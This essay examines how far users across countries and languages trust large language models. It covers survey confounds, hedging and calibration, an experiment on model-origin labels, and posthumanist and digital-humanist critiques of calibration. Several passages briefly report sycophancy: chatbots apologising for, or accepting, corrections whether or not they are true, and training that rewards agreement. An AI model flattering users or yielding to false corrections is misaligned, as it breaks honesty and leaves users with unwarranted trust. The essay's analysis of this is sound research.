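
The 6% doesn't measure culture either. The researchers suggest that long waits for free mental health care may make British people more willing to value a chatbot's help, which would be an effect of institutions. They also suggest that chatbots may work better in English. People in some countries may also be more inclined to agree with any survey statement.

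High trust among users can coexist with doubts among the wider public. In Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026), 85% of British people wanted products and services to disclose their use of AI, compared with an average of 80% across 32 countries. The emotional-support survey asked only users about trust, so it left out people who distrusted chatbots too much to try them.

The largest recent survey, which began in November 2024, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems, but many more relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. Low stated trust therefore doesn't mean that people check AI output.

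National averages in such surveys combine culture with at least three other things:

- **Exposure and training.** Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, report that people in advanced economies have less AI training and literacy, by their own account, than people in emerging ones. Asking only whether someone has ever used AI no longer says much about exposure. In a 21-country survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) found that more than half of respondents had used it in the past year in every country but one.
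- **Income and economic prospects.** Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* links excitement about AI to a country's economic outlook. Someone who expects AI to bring growth may be more positive about it without having any view on whether its answers are true.
- **Institutions.** In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Southeast Asian countries are the most optimistic about AI and also the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. Their confidence in AI may partly be confidence that somebody is supervising it.

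Exposure to LLMs alone can create a large gap in average trust between countries. Suppose that in two countries, regular users rate their trust at 4.2 out of 5 and everyone else at 3.0. If 60% of people are regular users in the first country and 20% in the second, the national averages are 3.72 and 3.24. This gap of almost half a point would look like a cultural difference, even though each group's trust is the same in both countries.

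General attitudes toward AI can't be reduced to a single level of trust. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey in 32 countries, found that excitement and nervousness were almost equally common and often felt by the same people.

Even a perfect measure of national trust wouldn't show which country was better calibrated. Suppose people in one country expect 80 of a chatbot's next 100 answers to be right, and 82 are. People in another expect 50 to be right, and 65 are. The first country trusts the chatbot more and is also better calibrated, since its estimate is off by 2 answers rather than 15. Models answer less accurately in some languages, so good calibration would produce some differences in trust between countries. If chatbots do give British and American users better emotional support, those users' higher trust may be warranted.

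### Does a model's nationality affect its influence?

Users may also judge an answer by where the model comes from. *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) tested this in a randomised experiment with 403 American adults. All of them talked to GPT-4o, but half read that it was "DiscoveryAI", a new model from an American company, and the others that it was "ZhengheAI", a new model from a Chinese company.

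Participants first said how far they agreed with one of two statements: that national security requires some government surveillance, or that social media makes people stupid. The chatbot then argued against their position for three rounds. On a scale where 100 meant full agreement with the chatbot's side, average agreement rose from 25 to 36. Some of this rise may be random movement towards the middle, because everyone started below 50 and there was no control group that talked to the chatbot without being persuaded. This problem affects both labels equally, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them.

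Labeling the chatbot American or Chinese made no detectable difference to how far people changed their minds, and the data ruled out all but a fairly small effect. People also conceded points equally often to both chatbots. Only 10 of their 1,209 messages insulted the AI or its origin, and these were about equally common under the two labels.

Before the conversation, people rated the "Chinese" model lower on human-like trust, which covers good intentions and integrity, but no differently on functionality trust, which covers competence. Their lower trust didn't protect them from its arguments, just as lower trust in AI-written replies didn't protect people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

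Liu and colleagues conclude that labels of origin may offer weak protection against foreign influence. But ignoring the label wasn't a mistake in this experiment, because the two models were identical and made the same kinds of argument. It would be a mistake if one country's model were less accurate or its developers had a motive to mislead. The topics gave participants little reason to suspect such a motive, since China has no obvious stake in whether social media makes Americans stupid. The results might differ for a debate about Taiwan or trade, with a real Chinese model, or with Chinese participants and a model labeled American.

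### What designers can carry over from studies of English speakers

Designers can expect strong wording to increase reliance outside English too. In all four languages in the reliance task, people relied more on answers with strengtheners, such as "definitely", than on answers with weak or moderate markers of certainty. GPT-4o also used strengtheners in many wrong answers in all five languages it wrote in. Removing them from answers that are often wrong should therefore help in all five, although researchers have tested only widely spoken languages.

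The method of weighing the mistakes that hedges prevent against those they cause also works in other languages, but its numbers come from an experiment in English and need to be measured again for each language. If Japanese speakers take hedges less seriously than English speakers do, hedges will prevent fewer mistakes and also cause fewer, so designers can't tell in advance whether the net effect will be better or worse than in English.

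A hedge can convey a different level of confidence when translated. Raters classed "It is likely X" as moderate in English and "C'est probablement X" as moderate in French, but "Es ist wahrscheinlich X" as weak in German. A company that translated its English hedges word for word could therefore sound less sure in German than it intended.

Percentages avoid this problem, but when Terranova and colleagues compared several ways of obtaining a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions, the percentages that models stated were the worst calibrated, below even their hedges. A displayed percentage would have to come from the model's measured accuracy in the user's language rather than the model's own estimate.

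Designers should not adjust a chatbot's tone to the user's nationality based on survey averages. Britain and the Netherlands were furthest apart in the emotional-support survey, but a randomly chosen Dutch user would still have a higher trust score than a randomly chosen British user about 15% of the time, counting ties as half. Even if the averages reflected overreliance, a chatbot that added warnings for all British users and removed them for all Dutch users would treat many people wrongly.

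Designers would learn more from testing candidate phrases on speakers of each language. Participants should see complete answers, some right and some wrong, so that designers can choose phrases based on which answers people accept rather than how sure the phrases sound. Bilingual participants let designers compare the same person in two languages, but they may have picked up habits from English. A final test should therefore include people who use chatbots only in their own language.

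## What do posthumanist critics say about trust in LLMs?

Research on calibration usually treats the user and the model as separate, and assumes that the user's trust should match the model's reliability. Posthumanism, a family of theories that reject the human as the sole or separate source of agency and meaning, questions this separation. Critical posthumanists object to an old picture of the human as an independent mind that uses tools. In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, Herbrechter (2026) distinguishes critical posthumanism from the popular idea that technology is turning humans into "posthumans" who will replace them.

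### A description with two contributors

Suppose a student in Lyon, whose parents grew up in Morocco, asks a chatbot to help her describe Moroccan weddings for a school exhibition. Its draft describes a henna party and a bride who changes outfits several times during "a lavish traditional ceremony". She replies that her aunt's wedding in a mountain village was nothing like that, and the chatbot adds a sentence about rural weddings. She keeps the word "traditional", which her family never uses for its weddings, and a month later she uses it when telling a friend about her aunt.

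Anthropocentrism treats humans as the only ones who act and create meaning. On this view, the student wrote the description and the chatbot was a tool, like a pen. New materialists say that machines and other material things also help create meaning. They would count the chatbot as a contributor because its draft changed what she wrote and later what she said. For them, a contributor doesn't have to be conscious or mean anything by its words.

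The physicist and philosopher Karen Barad's concept of entanglement goes further. In *Meeting the Universe Halfway* (2007), Barad describes entangled things as lacking "an independent, self-contained existence". On this view, the student's idea of a Moroccan wedding and the chatbot's description of one would each have taken shape during the exchange, rather than existing complete beforehand.

This is easier to accept for the student than for the model. She left the conversation with a new word for her family's weddings, but the conversation did not change the model's weights, the numerical settings that determine its answers. Her messages affected its later replies to her, but they would affect its answers to other people only if the developer later used them in training.

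### How Jenks connects culture, trust and bias

The linguist Christopher Jenks applied these ideas to LLMs in a 2025 article. He begins with interculturality, the process in which people create cultural knowledge, such as beliefs and identities, by meeting one another. Most researchers in his field assume this takes at least two people, but Jenks argues that one person and an LLM are enough, since LLMs now translate, answer questions about taboo subjects and discuss the portrayal of marginalised communities with students.

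Jenks then argues that people tend to see machines as impartial, citing the research on algorithm appreciation. Users may therefore take a chatbot's account of racism, or of someone else's culture, as neutral. But people design the algorithms and supply the data, so the machine's biases are cultural biases. Even a refusal to take sides can seem biased. When Jenks asked ChatGPT whether Kim Jong Un was a bad person, it replied that the question was complex and subjective, and he points out that some users would object to that answer.

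Users also have to decide whether to trust the algorithms without being able to see how they work. Jenks concludes that people need some control over how LLMs represent them, such as the ability to correct a chatbot's depiction of their heritage or adjust a translation to their regional dialect.

Benchmarks such as BLEnD and CAMeL support Jenks's claim that LLMs are culturally biased, but his account of how bias arises is too simple. He writes that people imprint their prejudices on machines, and cites a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm used in American health care. Jenks says the algorithm treated Black patients as more expensive, but the study's main finding was nearly the reverse. The algorithm used predicted cost of care to estimate medical need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm underestimated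 how ill the Black patients were. This could happen even if none of the programmers were prejudiced. The researchers discovered the error by comparing the algorithm's scores with an outside standard, the patients' actual health.

### Did users change ChatGPT?

Jenks also claims that ChatGPT's responses evolve through its interactions with users, which would make the influence mutual. His evidence is ChatGPT's answers to a question he asked twice, "What does it mean to be part of a collective society?" On 24 February 2023, it named Japan and China among its examples, then apologised when challenged about generalising. On 22 January 2024, it named no countries and warned that cultural tendencies are broad generalisations.

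The two exchanges can't show that users caused the change. (This objection and the others in this part are not from published critics of Jenks.) OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and updated ChatGPT several times between the two dates, and Jenks refers readers to its release notes. The company may have trained the newer version to avoid generalisations about cultures even if no user had complained. It can also train models on users' conversations, so users may have had some effect, but we can't distinguish that effect from the company's decisions using the exchanges alone.

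Chance could also explain the difference, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If ChatGPT had not changed and named countries in half of its answers, it would name some in the first answer and none in the second a quarter of the time.

The 2023 apology is evidence of a different kind of influence, which lasts only as long as the conversation. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) describes how LLMs can reflect a user's preferences based on the user's prompts. This can happen without changing the model and may be plain sycophancy. Someone who had challenged a true statement might have received the same apology.

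A better test would be to have users correct the chatbot on some randomly chosen topics but not others, and to ask it each question many times, in new conversations, before and after the corrections. If answers changed more on the corrected topics, users would have caused the difference. Only the developer could easily run this test, since outsiders can't control what goes into training.

Jenks's proposal that users should be able to correct a chatbot has another problem if the corrections affect everyone's answers. Suppose 9,000 foreigners and 1,000 Moroccans discuss Moroccan weddings with a chatbot, and 5% of the foreigners and 30% of the Moroccans correct it. The foreigners would make 450 corrections and the Moroccans 300. If all corrections count equally, the foreigners have more influence even though they know less about the subject. To avoid this, the developer would have to decide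 whose corrections count for more, which would return some control to the company.

### Fostering trust or calibrating it

Jenks concludes that if societies believe LLMs bring a net benefit, trust in them "must be fostered and understood through research and reflection". Calibration has a different aim, because it sometimes requires less trust. For example, GPT-4.1 got most questions about daily life in Morocco wrong when they were asked in Arabic, so calibrating most people's trust in its answers to such questions would probably mean lowering it.

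On a generous reading, Jenks may mean that LLMs should first become worthy of more trust, since he wants researchers to examine bias and developers to include marginalised languages. But this is hard to reconcile with his definition of trust in LLMs as confidence that their data and output are impartial. He also holds that all meaning-making involves cultural bias. If it does, this kind of trust is always mistaken, and fostering it would spread a false belief.

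Letting users correct how a chatbot describes them could also raise trust for the wrong reason. The student in Lyon may trust the chatbot more because it accepted her correction about village weddings. If it would have accepted a false correction just as readily, her trust is unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because her trust doesn't depend on whether the chatbot is right.

### The LLM as an assemblage

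Celis Bueno and Markelj (2024), in *Towards a Posthumanist Critique of Large Language Models*, offer a more radical critique, aimed mainly at the linguist Emily Bender, who is known for calling LLMs "stochastic parrots". Bender defines meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. LLMs train on words alone, so on this definition they have no access to meaning. Bender worries that readers will imagine a mind behind the text and come to treat people more like machines.

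Celis Bueno and Markelj reply that this argument relies on an old hierarchy that ranks living speech above mere symbols. They trace it to Plato, who complained that written texts seem intelligent but only repeat themselves when questioned. The French philosopher Jacques Derrida rejected this hierarchy, arguing that writing shapes the speaker's mind in the first place. Bernard Stiegler extended the argument to all technology, claiming that humans became human only through their tools. If that is right, the human mind was never independent of technology, and its boundary with machines doesn't need defending.

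Their alternative combines four concepts from other theorists:

- **General ecology** treats humans, nature and technology as one system of relations. An LLM is then an assemblage that includes its developers, moderators and users as well as data, chips, cables, electricity and cooling water.
- **Machinic agency** places the ability to act in the connections between these parts, so neither the user nor the model has it alone.
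- **Machinic surplus value** is the profit that companies make from those connections, beyond what they gain from paid labour.
- **Cosmotechnics** is the philosopher Yuk Hui's term for the idea that different cultures can have different kinds of technology, based on different views of the world. It makes today's pursuit of productivity and profit one option among several.

Celis Bueno and Markelj's account has consequences for calibration, though they don't discuss it. In the wedding example, the student's trust would depend not only on her judgement of the chatbot but also on the company that made it friendly, the raters who rewarded this friendliness and the web pages that overrepresent expensive city weddings. Research on how training rewards agreement supports this part of their account.

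Their case against Bender is weaker. They show that Bender's argument has a long history, but an argument can rest on Plato's assumptions and still be right about LLMs. The two positions are also easier to combine than the article suggests, though this point does not come from the published debate. A reader can accept that writing and tools shape human minds and still hold that a chatbot doesn't intend to tell anyone anything, and would then have good reason to check the chatbot's claims.

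The article is also entirely theoretical. It describes the influence between user and model as reciprocal but doesn't compare how much each changes the other. In experiments, sycophantic chatbots affected users within a single conversation. Evidence that an individual user changes a model for anyone else is much harder to find.

### Doubts and rival accounts

Some posthumanists worry that their colleagues have welcomed AI too readily. In *Humanism strikes back?*, Cadman, Tanner and Pang (2025) argue that posthumanist scholars have done so because AI seems to undermine the idea of human uniqueness. They also argue that "technical self-development", meaning technical development that humans don't supervise, differs in kind from the other ways material things act. A theory that treats all of these alike could miss how human-centred current AI is, including its imitation of people. Posthumanists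 might then promote technologies that strengthen the human-centred outlook they oppose.

This objection matters for trust because a chatbot's human manner is mostly a design choice. A river shapes the people who live beside it, and a chatbot shapes its users, but saying only that both shape us leaves out the reason to be wary of the chatbot, which is that a company trained it to sound warm and agreeable.

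Digital humanism criticises technology using the humanist ideals of dignity and autonomy, but it is not simply the opposite of posthumanism. A position paper by Mayer, Prem and colleagues in the *Conference Proceedings of the 23rd STS Conference Graz 2025* describes it as a political response to digital dehumanisation and draws on feminist and ecological critics of traditional humanism. One of the paper's five theses is that trust in generative AI should become "a critical and reflective practice".

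Striano and Zanzotto (2025), in *Trust and Manipulation in Generative AI*, develop the digital humanist view of trust. They define trust as a judgement about whether a system is trustworthy in a given context, which is close to where calibration research starts. But they consider trust in generative AI "structurally misguided", because people have carried it over from deterministic technologies, which give the same output for the same input. Confident, human-sounding language makes this mistake worse. They argue that people should treat generative models as "storytellers" rather than "truth-tellers" because the models are probabilistic.

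Some evidence suggests that people do transfer trust in this way. Participants in *Rel-A.I.* relied on moderately confident phrases more often in mathematics than in law, as if the chatbot were a calculator. *What's It Like to Trust an LLM* draws the same contrast between LLMs and pocket calculators, and adds that calculators have no bias from training data.

Yet randomness isn't the main problem (this objection is not Striano and Zanzotto's own). A developer can remove most of it by making the model always choose the most probable next word, but the model would still make mistakes and would repeat them more consistently. Weather forecasts are probabilistic too, and people can learn how far to trust them. "Storyteller" also works like a blanket warning that applies equally to GPT-4.1's answers about France and Morocco, though its answers about France were right far more often.

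In *A Network Approach to Public Trust in Generative AI*, McIntyre, Conover and Russo (2025) explain trust at the level of a whole society. They draw on actor-network theory, which describes society as a network of people and things that affect one another. They argue that trust in generative AI comes from interactions across this network, including those with politicians, the media, universities and government bodies that have no part in developing AI. They criticise policies such as the European Commission's Trustworthy AI framework for concentrating on the AI industry, and argue that policymakers must first combat the "post-truth" crisis and restore trust in democratic institutions.

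This account fits the survey finding that the countries most optimistic about AI also tend to trust their governments to regulate it. It explains where trust comes from better than whether people should have it. If a popular politician praises a chatbot, public trust may rise while the chatbot's error rate stays the same. Trust in institutions is likewise worth restoring only as far as the institutions deserve it. McIntyre and colleagues' proposal therefore needs a measure of reliability that is independent of the network of opinions.

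### What should trust match if users affect reliability?

The main posthumanist challenge to calibration is to the idea that trust is right if it correctly reflects the objective qualities of whatever a person trusts. Zhu calls this the cognitive approach and criticises it. He argues that the qualities people notice depend on what they are doing. During breastfeeding, for example, a baby attends to the milk, while the mother may notice the baby's sucking pattern or adjust the lights. Similarly, *Self-Disclosure to AI* (2024) describes the posthumanist view that trust is a relation within a network of humans and machines, not a belief about the AI's own qualities.

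Calibration researchers can accept part of this because Lee and See's idea of functional specificity already ties trust to a particular task. Parashou, writing for an institute at the Technical University of Munich, describes a political analyst, a journalist and a voter who use the same system and judge its reliability differently. All three could be right if they ask it different things.

But reliability also depends on the user, which is harder to accommodate. Models make more errors when a question includes the user's wrong guess, and in Koyuturk and colleagues' study, users' mistakes made the advice worse. Someone who trusts a chatbot may also write different prompts from someone who doubts it, in which case her trust changes the reliability it is supposed to match.

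A simple model, which is not from the posthumanist literature, shows that this doesn't make calibration impossible. Let $t$ be the chance that a user gives the chatbot's answers of being right, and let $r(t)$ be the share that are right when she uses it with that level of trust. Her trust is calibrated when

$$t = r(t)$$

Suppose more trusting users write less careful prompts, so that $r(t) = 0.9 - 0.2t$, where $t$ is the share of answers a user expects to be right and $r(t)$ is the share that are right. A user who expects 90% will get 72%, and one who expects 50% will get 80%. Expectation and result match at 75%. At least one such point always exists if reliability changes smoothly with trust.

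The posthumanist challenge does change where users should look for the right level of trust. Benchmarks use standard questions, which usually don't include a user's own guesses, so a score may be wrong for a particular person's conversations. Her trust should match the reliability of the answers she gets when she asks questions in her own way.

The model still requires a standard of "right" outside the conversation, and many questions have one. The traveller and her chatbot can influence each other without changing the visa rules. The student can ask people in Fez whether brides there usually change outfits several times. If they say no, the description she and the chatbot produced was wrong, even if she was satisfied with it.

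A follower of Barad might answer that every measurement depends on a procedure, so even this standard isn't independent of people. For example, GPT-4.1 scored much higher on everyday cultural knowledge when the questions were multiple-choice than when they required short answers. But each score is a fact about a stated procedure, which other people can repeat. A user needs the score from the procedure most like her own use, not one that holds for every way of asking.

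### When a cultural description has no agreed answer

Trust is harder to calibrate for statements such as "Moroccan weddings are traditional" or "Japan is a collective society", because nobody can look up the right answer. A survey can still check some of their content, such as how many people in Japan put their family's wishes before their own, or how many Moroccans would call their weddings traditional. If a chatbot writes "most Moroccans in this survey described their weddings as traditional", that claim is either true or false, so users can calibrate their trust in it as usual.

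The survey doesn't settle whether the word is fair, or whose opinion should count. People in Fez, the aunt's village and Lyon might disagree, and a description that the majority accepts could erase the village's view. BLEnD handles a mild version of this problem by accepting any answer that one of its local participants gave. That works for breakfast foods, but accepting every description of a disputed history would make the test meaningless.

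Calibration can help a reader judge whether a chatbot reports such a disagreement accurately, but not which side to take. Jenks's demand for control makes the most sense here, because the people being described have a strong claim to be heard when there is no outside authority. ChatGPT's more cautious answer in 2024 isn't a full solution. It was harder to fault than the earlier one partly because it made fewer specific claims, and a reader learns little about any particular culture from a caveat that applies to all of them.

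A few descriptions can become true because people believe them. Suppose a chatbot calls a certain dish a town's traditional festival food, although hardly anyone there eats it. If everyone doubts the claim, it stays false. If everyone believes it, restaurants and families start making the dish, and after some years the claim is true. In the model, $r(0) = 0$ and $r(1) = 1$, so complete doubt and complete trust are both calibrated, and choosing between them means deciding what the town wants its festival to be. The posthumanist objection holds in cases like this, because there is no fixed reliability for trust to match until people have decided how to act.

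Such cases are probably rare, and they usually concern the future of a custom, since believing the chatbot can't change what the town's grandparents ate.

### Does shared agency let companies off?

If users, models and data all help to produce an answer, a company might argue that it isn't responsible for the result. Celis Bueno and Markelj cite Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, who accept that the critique of the independent author "undermines the very notions of authority, authorship, and responsibility". The sociologist Mark Carrigan raises a related worry in his blog post *Posthumanism provides an (inadvertent) intellectual foundation for the legal claim of LLM personhood*. But he doesn't want to return to a humanism based on individual abilities, because machines keep reproducing those abilities. He prefers the sociologist Pierpaolo Donati's relational humanism as a possible alternative.

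Posthumanists have a partial answer. Celis Bueno and Markelj warn that blurring the boundary between humans and machines without accounting for unequal power "risks being complicit" in a project of total control, so they call LLMs "control assemblages". *Posthuman Ethics for AI* (2025) criticises the industry's centralised business model and supports resistance to monopolies. In *Bruno Latour and Artificial Intelligence*, Venturini uses actor-network theory to locate the risks of AI in the industry that profits from people's attention.

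Relational ethics, a separate tradition, is more specific about who is involved. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) recommends treating trust in AI as trust in the relationships it mediates, including those with developers, deployers and lawmakers. On this view, a user who trusts an airline's chatbot is trusting the airline, which is the party she can hold to account.

The worry also rests on a confusion between causing something and being responsible for it, although posthumanist critics don't put it this way. The weather and the road can contribute to a car crash, but a court can still hold the manufacturer of faulty brakes liable. Responsibility depends on who had a duty and the power to prevent the harm. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the passenger's question helped produce the chatbot's misleading answer, but only the airline could have corrected the chatbot or taken it offline, so it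 made sense to hold the airline liable.

McIntyre and colleagues' wording is riskier here. They write that generative AI systems "cannot be simply considered products to be regulated", because they are active social actors. They want to add policies beyond the AI industry, but calling an LLM a product also makes it natural to ask who made it and whether it is defective. Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. A court could accept that chatbots influence society as actors do and still treat them as products when deciding who is liable.

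Celis Bueno and Markelj want regulation to cover the whole assemblage that produces and uses LLMs, but they don't say what each part would have to do. Someone drafting a law would need to know, for instance, whether the developer must test its model's descriptions of Moroccan customs, whether the school must check what it puts on display, and who a Moroccan visitor can complain to if both fail.
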